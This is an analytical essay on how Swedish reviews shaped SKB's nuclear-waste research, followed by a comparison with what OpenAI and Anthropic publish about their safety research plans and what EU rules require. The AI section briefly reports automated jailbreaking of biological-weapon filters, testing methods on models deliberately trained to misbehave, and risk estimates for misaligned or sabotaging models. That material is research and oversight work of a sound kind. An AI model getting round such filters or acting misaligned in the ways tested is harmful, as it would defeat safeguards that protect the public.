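SSM also criticised SKB's planning for the system as a whole. The six operating reactors have a planned life of 60 years. SKB described how longer or shorter lives would affect the repository space it needs, but SSM found that it had not sufficiently explained what longer lives would mean for the facilities that store and dispose of the fuel. These might have to operate for longer, or SKB might need new licences for extra capacity. Fuel from the last years of operation must also spend time in interim storage before it meets the requirements for disposal, which affects when SKB can close the store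 and the repository. SSM wanted later programmes to give dates. A delay or extension in one part of the system changes the plans for the others, and the programme review can examine these effects better than supervision of one facility at a time. For example, SFR is currently being extended and cannot receive waste during the work, so the power plants have to store more of it themselves.

Possible changes to the repository's design get less attention. SSM is reviewing the design in SKB's preliminary safety report, and it told SKB that it would take no position on alternative designs mentioned in plans attached to that application. It also objected to SKB including studies of changes made for other reasons, such as saving money, in the research programme, because SSM would then need much more detail to judge each study's purpose. Stockholms universitet got the impression from the programme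 that SKB might propose substantial changes to the canister and its insert when it applies for approval of a preliminary safety report. SSM would presumably examine such changes once SKB applied to make them, but by then SKB would have done much of the development work.

### The dispute over openness

Stockholm University wrote that openness had worsened and that outside bodies now found it harder to review the programme. A passage in the 2022 licence for the spent fuel repository calls on SKB to show that the repository meets the legal requirements despite five remaining uncertainties about the canister. The university took this as a condition of the licence and argued that SKB should therefore report its canister research in detail.

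That may be a misreading. The environmental court listed the same five uncertainties in 2018, in almost the same words, and SKB submitted its evidence on them in 2019, before it received the licence. The government may simply have been summarising the court's opinion. The university's practical argument does not depend on the answer. The university thought comments from outside specialists would be valuable to SSM even if SSM itself took no position on licensed facilities.

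The Geological Survey (SGU) praised SKB's research but found the programme less thorough and transparent than the previous one. SKB had listed its results briefly in bullet points, and SGU found it hard to judge why the company had prioritised some areas over others. The Swedish Geotechnical Institute (SGI), a government agency for soil and rock engineering, called the programme pared down and general, and said it did not explain why SKB had chosen the research it planned. These complaints closely resemble the government's demand, after the 2013 programme, that SKB explain how it justified its research.

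SGI understood why SKB had cut the detail, since the company had sent SSM more detailed programmes with its preliminary safety report. But SGI still wanted to know how SKB would collect critical data at repository depth during construction and use them to reduce the uncertainties in its model of the rock. It also suggested a short summary of how each set of results had reduced uncertainty and led to the next activities. In its assessment of that part of the programme, SSM did not take up these requests.

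The Kalmar county board wanted the programme to keep covering licensed activities because of its role in public scrutiny. Östhammar, the municipality that will host the spent fuel repository, said the openness so far had been important for local trust. The Swedish Nuclear Society and Women in Nuclear liked the programme's structure but wanted a somewhat clearer account of what SKB had done since receiving the licences.

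Other bodies were satisfied with the programme. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences called it well structured and detailed, and thought its account of current research led logically to the proposals for further work. The local safety board at the Oskarshamn plant found the description of the waste system thorough and clear. The municipalities of Oskarshamn and Kävlinge had no objections, although Oskarshamn said it had considered the programme only in general terms and had taken no position on the science.

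A group in Sundsvall that campaigns against nuclear power and nuclear weapons made a more basic complaint, that SKB treated KBS-3 as the final choice and studied only details within it. The group thought the programme should instead identify gaps in knowledge and test whether the method is safe in the long term. SSM handles questions about the safety of a licensed method mainly through supervision, so the group was asking for a kind of review that the programme no longer provides.

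The government had anticipated this problem. In its December 2023 decision, it agreed with the Council for Nuclear Waste that continued openness was very important. It set a condition that SKB ask SSM how to report research on licensed facilities, assuming that such reporting would continue. But it let SKB and SSM decide the form of the reporting, and did not require them to consult the universities and agencies that would have to rely on it.

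SKB intends to publish its research results in the open literature, so the cuts do not make its findings secret. But published articles are a poor substitute for the programme because they describe finished work, and outside specialists need to see the plan for a study to influence it. SSM's decision not to judge licensed facilities is no reason for SKB to publish less about them, since SSM could have declined to comment on a detailed account as easily as on a short one.

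In return for less detail on the licensed repositories, SSM expected a more coherent and detailed account of the facilities that still lack a licence. But SKB's account of SFL, the remaining repository, was almost the same in 2025 as in 2022.

Outsiders have few other ways to take part in the process. The March 2026 bill would let environmental organisations appeal against licences and safety conditions decided by an authority, but the provision granting this right does not mention SSM's later decisions on construction and operation.

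### Reviewing without the Council

The Council for Nuclear Waste was well placed to comment on licensed facilities because it had a government mandate to review the programme but made no supervisory decisions that its comments could prejudge. The Council was not among the twenty bodies that commented in the latest consultation round, which is consistent with MKG's report that it had been dismantled by December 2023.

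The Council's opinion on the 2022 programme gives an idea of what the reviews have lost. According to extracts quoted by Stockholms universitet, the Council wanted SKB to describe the strengths and weaknesses of its safety assessment in a way that non-experts could follow. It asked how SKB checked the computer models behind the assessment, and wanted those models to become a separate research area. It also asked SKB to develop ways of testing every part of the canister without damaging it. The university said the 2025 programme contained neither a summary of how SKB would develop the safety assessment nor the testing methods. It cited the Council's earlier comments at length because it thought them important and could not tell whether SKB had answered them.

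SSM passes every consultation reply to the government in full, so ministers can still read criticism that SSM does not share. But each reply covers the sender's own field or local concerns and comes from a body with other work to do. The Council could examine the whole programme, advise the government directly and return to the same question three years later. A condition the government set in 2023 required SKB to consider the Council's comments again. There will be no such comments on the 2028 programme unless the government sets up another body. Kärnkraftsprövningsutredningen saw reason to consider whether Sweden needs further councils or boards to scrutinise the handling of radioactive waste.

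### Separate programmes for new reactors

The same inquiry proposed a different arrangement for new reactors. Their waste will not fit into the repositories that exist or that SKB now plans, and the inquiry expects a wider range of reactor types, owners and waste than in the 1980s, when the owners all had large light-water reactors and needed similar solutions at about the same time. It would therefore divide the functions of the present programme between two documents:

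| | Research programme | National strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Each holder of a licence for a new reactor | A joint company that the licence holders must join |
| What it covers | Research for the waste from that reactor | Facilities, timing and responsibilities for all the new waste |
| Who approves it | SSM | The government |
| How often | Every three years | Every three years |

The owners would review their research needs first, and the joint company would use them a year later in drafting the strategy. Later disposal would have to follow the strategy unless there were exceptional reasons not to. The government could attach conditions to the strategy or send it back if it had serious shortcomings.

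Under the inquiry's proposal, owners would have to do more research where there was more uncertainty. An owner of a light-water reactor could rely largely on KBS-3, whereas an owner planning a new type of fuel cycle would have to do much more. That owner might also have to study an established alternative until the time came to choose between them, which would give real force to the requirement that research be "all-sided". SSM invites comments on the present programme only by custom, and the inquiry wanted a new ordinance to require this.

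However, the public would see a new owner's first programme late, because it would be due within three years after the reactor entered routine operation. Until then, SSM would examine the owner's research plans as part of licensing. The 1984 programme, by contrast, was part of the application to load fuel into the last two reactors.

These proposals had not become law by the summer of 2026. The Swedish Government based its March bill on an earlier licensing report from the same inquiry and did not include the proposed waste law. The year's two amendments to the Act did not change the programme duty. Unless Parliament passes a separate waste law first, a company that obtains a licence for a new reactor will have to draw up its programme in consultation with the existing owners.

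## How far the reviews steered SKB's research

No Swedish government is known to have rejected a programme. Governments have usually approved the programme and asked for something more, and SKB has nearly always replied with a document. Whether SKB also changed its research depended mostly on what the request would cost and whether it needed the answer to get a site or a licence.

### Approvals with requests attached

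According to *Model or Muddle* (Kåberger and Swahn, 2015), no government had yet blocked a programme. The government has since approved the 2013 programme, the 2022 programme (in December 2023) and, according to the Government Offices, the 2025 programme (on 18 June 2026).

The early decisions are the easiest to follow. In 2010, shortly before SKB applied for its licence, SSM wanted to know how the company had handled the regulators' earlier comments. The consultant it hired, Toverud (2010), in *SKI:s och SSI:s synpunkter på SKB:s FoU/Fud-program 1986-2007*, summarised each review and the government decision that followed. His account, together with the borehole decision of January 2000, gives this record:

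| Programme | Decision | What the government asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | November 1987 | Nothing precise; general remarks on the order of decisions and on information about siting |
| 1989 | December 1990 | A study of a demonstration-scale repository; continued follow-up of other methods |
| 1992 | December 1993 | A supplement on siting, design, safety assessments and how early decisions bind later ones |
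| Supplement of 1994 | May 1995 | Technical requirements for the barriers; feasibility studies in five to ten places |
| 1995 | December 1996 | An analysis of the whole disposal system, including alternatives; a full assessment of long-term safety |
| 1998 | January 2000 | A supplement on boreholes and on the effects of building nothing; two conditions on choosing sites |

The government therefore asked for something specific in five decisions in a row, all made while SKB was preparing or carrying out its search for a site. Toverud's summaries do not always separate binding conditions from things SKB "should" do, so the table includes both as requests.

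The later record has more gaps. The government ordered SKB to consult the regulators regularly. These consultations began in 2001, and Toverud lists meetings for every year up to 2009. In March 2009 SKB also supplemented its 2007 programme. This was the third supplement, and SKB probably calls the 2025 programme its eighteenth because it counts the three supplements along with the fifteen programmes from 1984 onwards. After the 2013 programme, the government asked for a clearer structure, and its December 2023 decision on the 2022 programme set three light conditions for the next one.

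The light control was partly deliberate. As the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste pointed out in 2017, the government wrote in the bill behind the 1984 Act that the reactor owners were independently responsible for the research and that conditions should not be used to control it in detail. Under this principle, a government could tell SKB which question to answer but would hesitate to tell it which experiment to run.

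### The five cases side by side

| Question | What reviewers asked | What the government required | What SKB did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site | Clear methods and criteria | A supplement (1993) | Published criteria and a procedure, and largely kept to the procedure | 8 months to answer; 16 years to choose Forsmark |
| Other disposal methods | Real study of alternatives, above all boreholes | A description of the research needed (2000) | Described the research and declined to do it | 11 months to answer; the research never started |
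| Copper corrosion | More work on corrosion, later tests combining it with radiation | Nothing specific to copper in 2023 | Gave new evidence after the court's opinion; still considering the main radiation test | 15 months after the court's opinion; three review rounds without the radiation test |
| Long-lived waste (SFL) | Firmer design, siting factors and waste data | Only to consider reviewers' comments (2023) | Compared designs and assessed one; changed little after 2019 | 10 years to start comparing designs; waste data still incomplete |
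| Licensed facilities | Several outside bodies wanted detailed reporting | Consultation with SSM on the form of reporting (2023) | Held three meetings and cut the detail | 21 months to the next programme |

SKB responded fastest when the government asked for a written account. Such a condition is easy to check, but it can be met without new research, as happened in the borehole case. The clearest case of outside pressure producing new evidence is copper, where the pressure came mainly from a licence application and a court.

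### Requests that worked and requests that came back

The long-term safety assessment is a useful test because SKI first recommended it and the government later required it. In its comments on the 1986 programme, SKI suggested that SKB carry out complete assessments like the one it had made for KBS-3 in 1983. SKI found SKB's next assessment, SKB 91, too narrow and said it did not show that all the necessary questions were solved. In March 1993 SKI urged SKB to start a complete assessment as soon as possible, arguing that this did not require a site because much of the knowledge involved was the same everywhere. Three years later SKB had still not produced one, and SKI noted that the last full assessment was 13 years old.

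The government required a new safety assessment in December 1996, and SKB published it, as SR 97, in 1999. So SKB delivered within three years of a government decision what SKI had been seeking for about a decade. But by then SKB also had its own reason to finish the work. It wanted the authorities to endorse KBS-3 before it chose places to drill, and SKI had told it that a clearer endorsement would require a new safety assessment.

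SKI's advice on the order of the siting work has a similar history. After the 1994 supplement, SKI recommended that SKB complete all its feasibility studies before choosing the first place to drill. SKB did not respond in its 1995 programme. In December 1996 the government said that the municipalities should have SKB's collected studies before any site investigations began, and SKB published its integrated account in 2000, before drilling. The referendums in Storuman and Malå had slowed the search by then, so the government's decision may only partly explain the timing.

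SKB acted on some advice without the government's help. SKI complained that SKB's *General Siting Study 95* did not compare coastal with inland sites, or northern with southern Sweden. SKB produced a report on these comparisons for the 1998 programme, although it reached SKI only in January 1999, after the review had begun. The comparisons required no drilling and did not threaten SKB's plan.

Even the government had to ask twice about alternatives to KBS-3 and the consequences of building no repository. The system analysis it ordered in December 1996 was supposed to cover both subjects, but the government asked about them again in January 2000.

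Reviewers sometimes made it hard for SKB to comply. Toverud found that the regulators had repeatedly called for new long-term experiments on the clay buffer and tunnel backfill without saying exactly what SKB still had to investigate. He concluded that SSM had to decide which tests it wanted before it could set conditions on them. In its review of the 1989 programme, SKI asked for a thorough comparison of blasting the tunnels and boring them with a machine. In 2010 Toverud still listed the evaluation of the two methods among the matters SSM had to settle.

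Disagreement among the reviewers also gave SKB more freedom. When the company dropped the WP-Cave design, SKI had no objection, but SSI thought it was too early. The two also disagreed over siting. A group led by the National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel had proposed finding sites by screening a broad selection on geological grounds. SKB refused to follow the whole procedure because it expected difficult and drawn-out political debates in many municipalities. SKI accepted this argument, but SSI did not.

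The government gave SKB mixed guidance on boreholes. In December 1990 it told SKB to keep following other methods and not to commit too early, but in the same decision it judged boreholes less suitable. Four years later even SSI, which had pressed hardest for alternatives, interpreted a government statement as approval in principle to develop KBS-3 and give other methods lower priority.

Cost explains much of the rest. In 2010, ten years after the government had asked what a fair comparison with boreholes would require, SKB wrote that a strict comparison was still impossible because knowledge of the two methods was at such different levels, though it had put considerable resources into comparing them as far as it could. In a parallel report, SKB noted that the nuclear industry would have to develop the drilling technology further. To comply, SKB would have had to pay to develop a competitor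 to its own method, and no coming decision depended on the result. The SFL requests also had little force because SKB does not plan to apply for that licence for many years.

### SKB's account and the critics' account

SKB commissioned and published a history of its method, *Utvecklingen av KBS-3-metoden* (Söderberg, 2010), which addresses how far the reviews influenced its research. Söderberg had headed the National Board, which reviewed the first programmes, from 1985 to 1992. Two former SKB managers and two former regulators checked his draft. The history is therefore well informed, but all five had helped to run the system it describes.

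In the foreword, SKB's environmental manager Erik Setzman asks whether outside scrutiny led to concrete changes that would not otherwise have happened. He replies that SKB's job was to propose a solution and the state's was to set requirements and judge the proposal. Strong criticism, ultimately from the government, would very probably have redirected the work, he writes, but the reviews supported SKB's main direction and called for deeper work on subjects such as copper corrosion, groundwater, clay, retrieving canisters and other disposal methods. Setzman credits the reviews with making it easier for SKB to meet the legal requirement for comprehensive research.

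That modest claim only partly answers whether the reviews led to concrete changes. Söderberg does identify one change that came from a review, the demonstration stage in the 1992 programme, but it did not last. After the 1998 programme, SKB began planning for a few years of "trial operation" followed by routine operation, a more ordinary way to start a plant.

Several larger changes predate the reviews. In 1977 the project's engineers planned to lay canisters horizontally in tunnels, surrounded by a mixture of sand and clay. By 1978 they had switched to upright canisters in drilled holes, because blocks of compacted clay made a better buffer. In 1983 they cut the copper wall from 20 to 10 centimetres, which they concluded would be enough, and the thinner wall let them put whole fuel assemblies inside. By the 1992 programme SKB had reduced the copper to 5 centimetres around a steel container.

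Kåberger and Swahn are much harsher, writing that "the system has allowed the industry to do as it wants". They argue that the programmes were practically the state's only way to influence SKB's work, and that the state's only real threat, stopping the reactors, was too blunt to use. In their view the industry had "captured" SKI in the 1980s and 1990s. SSI was more critical but had no direct access to the government in these reviews, so SKI could filter what ministers heard. When the chapter appeared, Swahn headed the campaign group MKG and was an opponent in the licence case.

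This account is partly right. The government never used a programme decision to force SKB to develop another method, and the Council for Nuclear Waste also observed that the company had made little effort to study alternatives. But the account understates the state's powers, because the government could set binding conditions without stopping any reactors. Toverud's summaries also suggest that "captured" is too strong. In the 1990s SKI criticised SKB's siting criteria, safety assessments, canister plans and comparison of methods, noting that the comparison had come from people with close ties to KBS-3. In 1996 it told SKB not to neglect corrosion, eleven years before the KTH researchers' best-known paper. SKI was often a demanding technical reviewer, but it accepted SKB's main choice. When it reviewed the 2001 programme, it found that the programme complied with the law, called the research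 good and still considered KBS-3 the most suitable method.

SKB and its critics agree that the reviews left the main direction unchanged. Setzman says this was because there was no strong criticism, while Kåberger and Swahn say the reviews lacked force. The licensing of KBS-3 in 2022 gives SKB's explanation some support, because the method passed a much harder examination than any programme review, and Kåberger and Swahn had warned that nobody could take the licence for granted. But the licence cannot show that a properly funded alternative would have been worse, so it does not fully answer the critics.

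The influence of the earlier reviews is also hard to judge, because Toverud could trace SKB's replies to the regulators clearly only from the 2001 programme onwards. In 1989 SKB published a collection of comments on its first programme, with its replies, but it did not keep up a record that an outsider could easily follow. Some advice from the 1990s may therefore have shaped the research without leaving a trace.

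### Licensing, local politics and money

Licensing is the strongest rival explanation, but it is not entirely separate from the reviews. SSM wrote in its preface to Toverud's report that the regulators had tried to influence the programmes partly so that future licence applications would meet the requirements. The same regulators would later examine those applications, so SKB learned from their comments on clay or copper what it would have to prove. SKB could ignore such comments for a while, but this became riskier as the application approached. SSM's *Granskningsrapport Systemövergripande frågor* (2018) concluded that, from a radiation safety standpoint, SKB had met its duties under the Environmental Code in developing and siting KBS-3.

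Kåberger and Swahn object that this leaves hard questions until too late, because the regulator could insist on answers only once SKB applied. The court's 2018 opinion fits their argument. After more than thirty years of programmes, the court still found five uncertainties about the canister serious enough to withhold its support.

The 1977 Stipulation Act barred new reactors from starting without a safe solution for the waste. This put a deadline on a running business, which can produce an answer very quickly but also gives everyone a reason to accept a weak one. The industry set up the KBS project in late 1976, when the law was on its way, and published its first disposal method in December 1977. According to Kåberger and Swahn, the case for starting Ringhals 3 depended on finding rock without cracks. Drilling had found none, but the government accepted a part of the Sternö site in southern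 Sweden where nobody had drilled, and so no cracks had been found.

Local consent influenced where SKB could investigate more than the reviews did, since four municipalities left the search by referendum or council decision. But the reviews did strengthen the municipalities. In its May 1995 decision on SKB's research programme, the government told SKI to pay each municipality with a feasibility study up to SEK 2 million a year from the Nuclear Waste Fund.

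Persson explained that the fund also covers the owners' research and development programmes. Necessary research therefore has secure funding, but a study that reveals a problem can lead to expensive changes to the plan and higher fees for the owners. Kåberger and Swahn add that whoever discovers a risk has to pay to reduce it, while the damage may not have to be paid for until long afterwards. They also complain that independent researchers could not use the fund for critical work. The incentive to avoid finding problems would explain SKB's reluctance over boreholes. It explains less well why SKB paid for laboratories to repeat the copper experiments that threatened its case, although by then SKB needed the results for its licence.

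The state was not always stricter than the industry about money either. SSM recommended a waste fee of 0.33 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 2012–2014, according to Kåberger and Swahn, but the government set it at 0.22.

Sweden made one of its largest choices about nuclear waste before the first research programme. It had originally planned to reprocess its spent fuel, which means separating out the uranium and plutonium for reuse. By 1980 the industry and the government had abandoned this plan because it cost more than direct disposal and because the United States was urging other countries to give up reprocessing. Later reviews examined how to bury whole fuel assemblies, but they had not created that policy.

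### Finland and Switzerland

Finland was the first country to start building a spent fuel repository, about eight years before Sweden. Its lead is weak evidence for or against any system of review, because the two programmes share too much research to count as separate tests. Finland's waste company, Posiva, uses KBS-3 and has worked with SKB on a version with horizontal canisters.

Switzerland differs more in who runs the search for a site. The Federal Office of Energy leads the Swiss search and regional conferences take part, while a waste company, Nagra, plans the repositories. In Sweden, SKB led the search and rejected parts of the screening procedure that the National Board's group proposed. The Swiss search was still under way in 2016, seven years after SKB chose Forsmark. State leadership gives officials more control over how a site is selected, but the Swiss example does not suggest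 that it would have produced a Swedish site sooner.

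## What AI developers publish about their safety research

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Most also do safety research, which studies how to make models behave as intended, detect when they don't, and stop people from using them to cause serious harm. A safety researcher might build a test for deception, study what happens inside a model (a field called interpretability) or design filters that block questions about weapons.

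AI developers publish many of their safety research results, but they less often publish plans for the research they intend to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily announced such plans. The laws passed so far deal mainly with how developers assess and manage risk.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike. The team was to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work over the same period. Other parts of an AI company also want the specialised chips that large experiments need, so this was a promise about priorities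 as well as money.

The research plan was short but fairly specific. OpenAI wanted to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it at great scale to work on the control of stronger systems. Getting there would take three steps:

- a way to train models on tasks too difficult for people to judge, partly by using AI to help with the judging
- automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model
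- tests on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, to see whether the other methods caught them

OpenAI said success would include convincing other specialists in machine learning and safety with evidence and arguments. It expected its priorities to change and said it planned to share more of its roadmap later.

OpenAI did not say how it would count the 20% of computing power it had promised the safety team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to that share. His half-dozen sources, who knew the team's work, said it got far less through the normal budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget rounds. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5%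 a year, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end.

These readings differ a great deal. If OpenAI's computing capacity doubled every year after 2023, then by the fourth year a fifth of the 2023 capacity would be 2.5% of the total, and a twentieth would be about 0.6%. Even on the more generous reading, safety research's share would shrink.

It was also unclear who should get the computing power. OpenAI had pledged it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. Kahn reported a shortfall for that team, which does not prove that OpenAI would have missed 20% if other teams' work were counted. The pledge's four-year period also runs until July 2027. In the summer of 2024, after US senators had asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that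 at least 20% of computing resources would go to safety efforts across the company. This was broader than the original purpose, and he gave no other figures.

By then the team no longer existed. Sutskever had voted with the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's access to chips got worse after that, although one said it had been poor from the beginning. In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

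OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned publicly the same week. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the work would become part of the company's broader research.

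Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by describing a different approach that put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for future ones. There are reasonable arguments for that choice, but OpenAI had changed its research direction less than a year into a four-year plan and had no obligation to explain the change to anyone outside the company.

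Nobody outside the company could check the pledge. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose vested equity for criticising it. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the computing power. The evidence that the team got much less computing power than it expected is fairly strong, because several insiders agreed and Leike said something similar under his own name.

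### What Anthropic replaced in 2026

Anthropic has written down more of its plans and kept a public record of what happened to them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The measures were grouped into tiers called AI Safety Levels, and more capable models would need higher tiers.

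Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed this basic arrangement. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, list what Anthropic dropped or weakened:

- It no longer implies that it will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable.
- It specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability, where it used to look two levels ahead.
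- It now presents protection against theft by the most capable states as a recommendation for the whole industry.
- It no longer promises a written case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

Williams and Freund also point out that the older promise would have let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

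Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gives three reasons for the change: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace. It has since clarified that it may still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. It has also promised to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

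In place of the old promises, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals, and regular Risk Reports on its models.

### The Roadmap's goals and their results

The Roadmap is the closest thing to a safety research plan in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The policy calls the Roadmap's goals "not hard commitments" and says Anthropic will grade its own progress openly. The board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of the directors, but the policy sets out no similar procedure for changing a goal. Employees, the board and the trust see the full Roadmap, and the public gets a redacted version.

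Anthropic (2026) publishes the goals with a log of changes, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording of goals it has finished or altered. Together they give this record of the first eight goals up to 19 October 2026:

| Goal | Target | State on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two started; their first results due and reported complete on 30 September |
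| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Done; two new policy goals added |
| Keep training in line with the company's published principles, and test the results | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired |
| Beat outside testers at getting round its filters | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
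| Automate investigations of attacks that use its models | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; two areas added |

Anthropic therefore counts four goals as complete, has retired one and is still working on three. Most of these goals concern security, company procedures or policy. Anthropic described the goal about outside testers, however, as a research problem on which progress might be hard to predict. It had been paying outsiders to find "jailbreaks", ways of making a model answer questions it should refuse, and wanted an internal method that matched or beat their combined findings.

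Anthropic tested an automated system on eight questions and three generations of the filters that guard against biological weapons, for a total of 24 comparisons. Anthropic reported that the system equalled the best human attempt once and beat it 23 times, and that it took one or two days where the outsiders had taken weeks or months. That is a clear result against a test set in advance, but the reported comparison covered only the biological filters, and the goal had also mentioned chemical weapons. Anthropic judged the result itself and said it would publish details later.

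One of the security projects shows how a target can change. Anthropic wanted to study how it would work on isolated networks under extreme security, and in April it promised an inventory of the components and a cost estimate by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on the list of security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had broadly done what mattered in the project, including working prototypes and the inventory, but had put little effort into physical security, which was part of the original description. It also said it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

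The goal that Anthropic retired was the only one in the Roadmap's alignment category, which is about making sure the models themselves don't cause harm. It concerned the "Constitution", a document describing how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The goal had four main parts:

- keeping the public version of the document up to date
- checking a representative sample of training data against it
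- using interpretability in assessments of each model's behaviour
- testing the assessments on models trained to misbehave

Anthropic reported that it had kept the document current and that interpretability now contributed evidence to all its recent model reports. It had also tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It checked the training data for a while, then stopped routine checks because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That was sensible, and a recent repeat also flagged nothing. The shortfall in tests on misaligned models is harder to dismiss, because in February Anthropic had said it needed more of them before it could call its arguments thoroughly tested.

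Anthropic said it would think further about which alignment goals were most effective. It still plans systematic alignment assessments under its policy, and its open monitoring goal includes checks for training that departs from the Constitution. But the Roadmap has had no dated alignment goal since October 2026, so outsiders have no such target to compare with next year's results.

The log is still useful. Anyone can see the original wording, the date of each change and the company's reason for it. By contrast, a consultant could trace SKB's replies to its regulators clearly only from 2001 onwards. Anthropic also says the older policy was a "forcing function", because a published requirement made departments cooperate on safeguards that might otherwise have waited. It says the policy pushed it to develop the filters against chemical and biological weapons that it activated in May 2025.

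The Roadmap is thin as a research plan. It has no overview of the questions Anthropic would have to answer to make much stronger systems safe, and no budget or staff numbers. When it first appeared, its furthest target was about sixteen months away. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit a minimum level of staff or investment to the goals. Anthropic also does a great deal of safety research that the Roadmap never mentions, so readers cannot use the Roadmap to judge what is missing from the company's research.

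### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover the company's released models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those already reported. It sets out the threats considered, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Most of the report is therefore about existing models, but it must also discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals Anthropic missed, which gives readers a regular account of the plan.

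Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. They see an almost complete text, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can recommend further ways to reduce risk, but the policy does not oblige Anthropic to follow their advice.

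The first review, by METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, examined one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, on the danger that a model might automate research in a sensitive field. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Its own confidence came partly from test results and other evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR published two versions of its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines covered in the second. The review thus prompted planned changes even though Anthropic's policy did not require it. It covered the evidence about an existing model and did not assess a programme of future research.

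Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In October, its Roadmap still had a passage dated February that described the risk of catastrophic sabotage as very low. Such a passage is easy to overlook, but a reviewer who read the Roadmap alongside the August estimate would probably have asked about it.

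Critics mainly complain that Anthropic still judges itself. Williams and Freund wrote that it would effectively be "grading its own homework", although they thought the Roadmap and the reports valuable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was harsher, objecting that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations do this kind of review yet. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good.

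Anthropic's earlier record shows both the value and the limits of self-reporting. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses that it disclosed in October 2024. In one, it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It also lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that the short deadline led to rushed tests. The argument may well have been right, but no outside body had to agree to the change.

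Anthropic has since promised to give independent evaluators deeper access by embedding them in the company. It also has two new policy goals. The first, due on 15 December 2026, is to propose how governments could support such access, including how to pay the evaluators and protect their independence. The second, due a month later, concerns ways to limit the speed of AI development.

### What the rules require

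The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under its AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a framework for managing risk. It sends this framework, and a report on each model the chapter covers, to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models.

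The framework must describe safety measures the company plans as well as those it already uses, and estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk. The Code also encourages signatories to advance the state of the art in safety. But a company can meet these terms by describing the safeguards it will apply to its next model, without saying what it still needs to find out or which experiments it will run. The Commission can demand safeguards for a model that raises serious concern, restrict the model or have it withdrawn. These powers apply to models on the market, whereas the Swedish government can set conditions on research every three years without first finding a problem.

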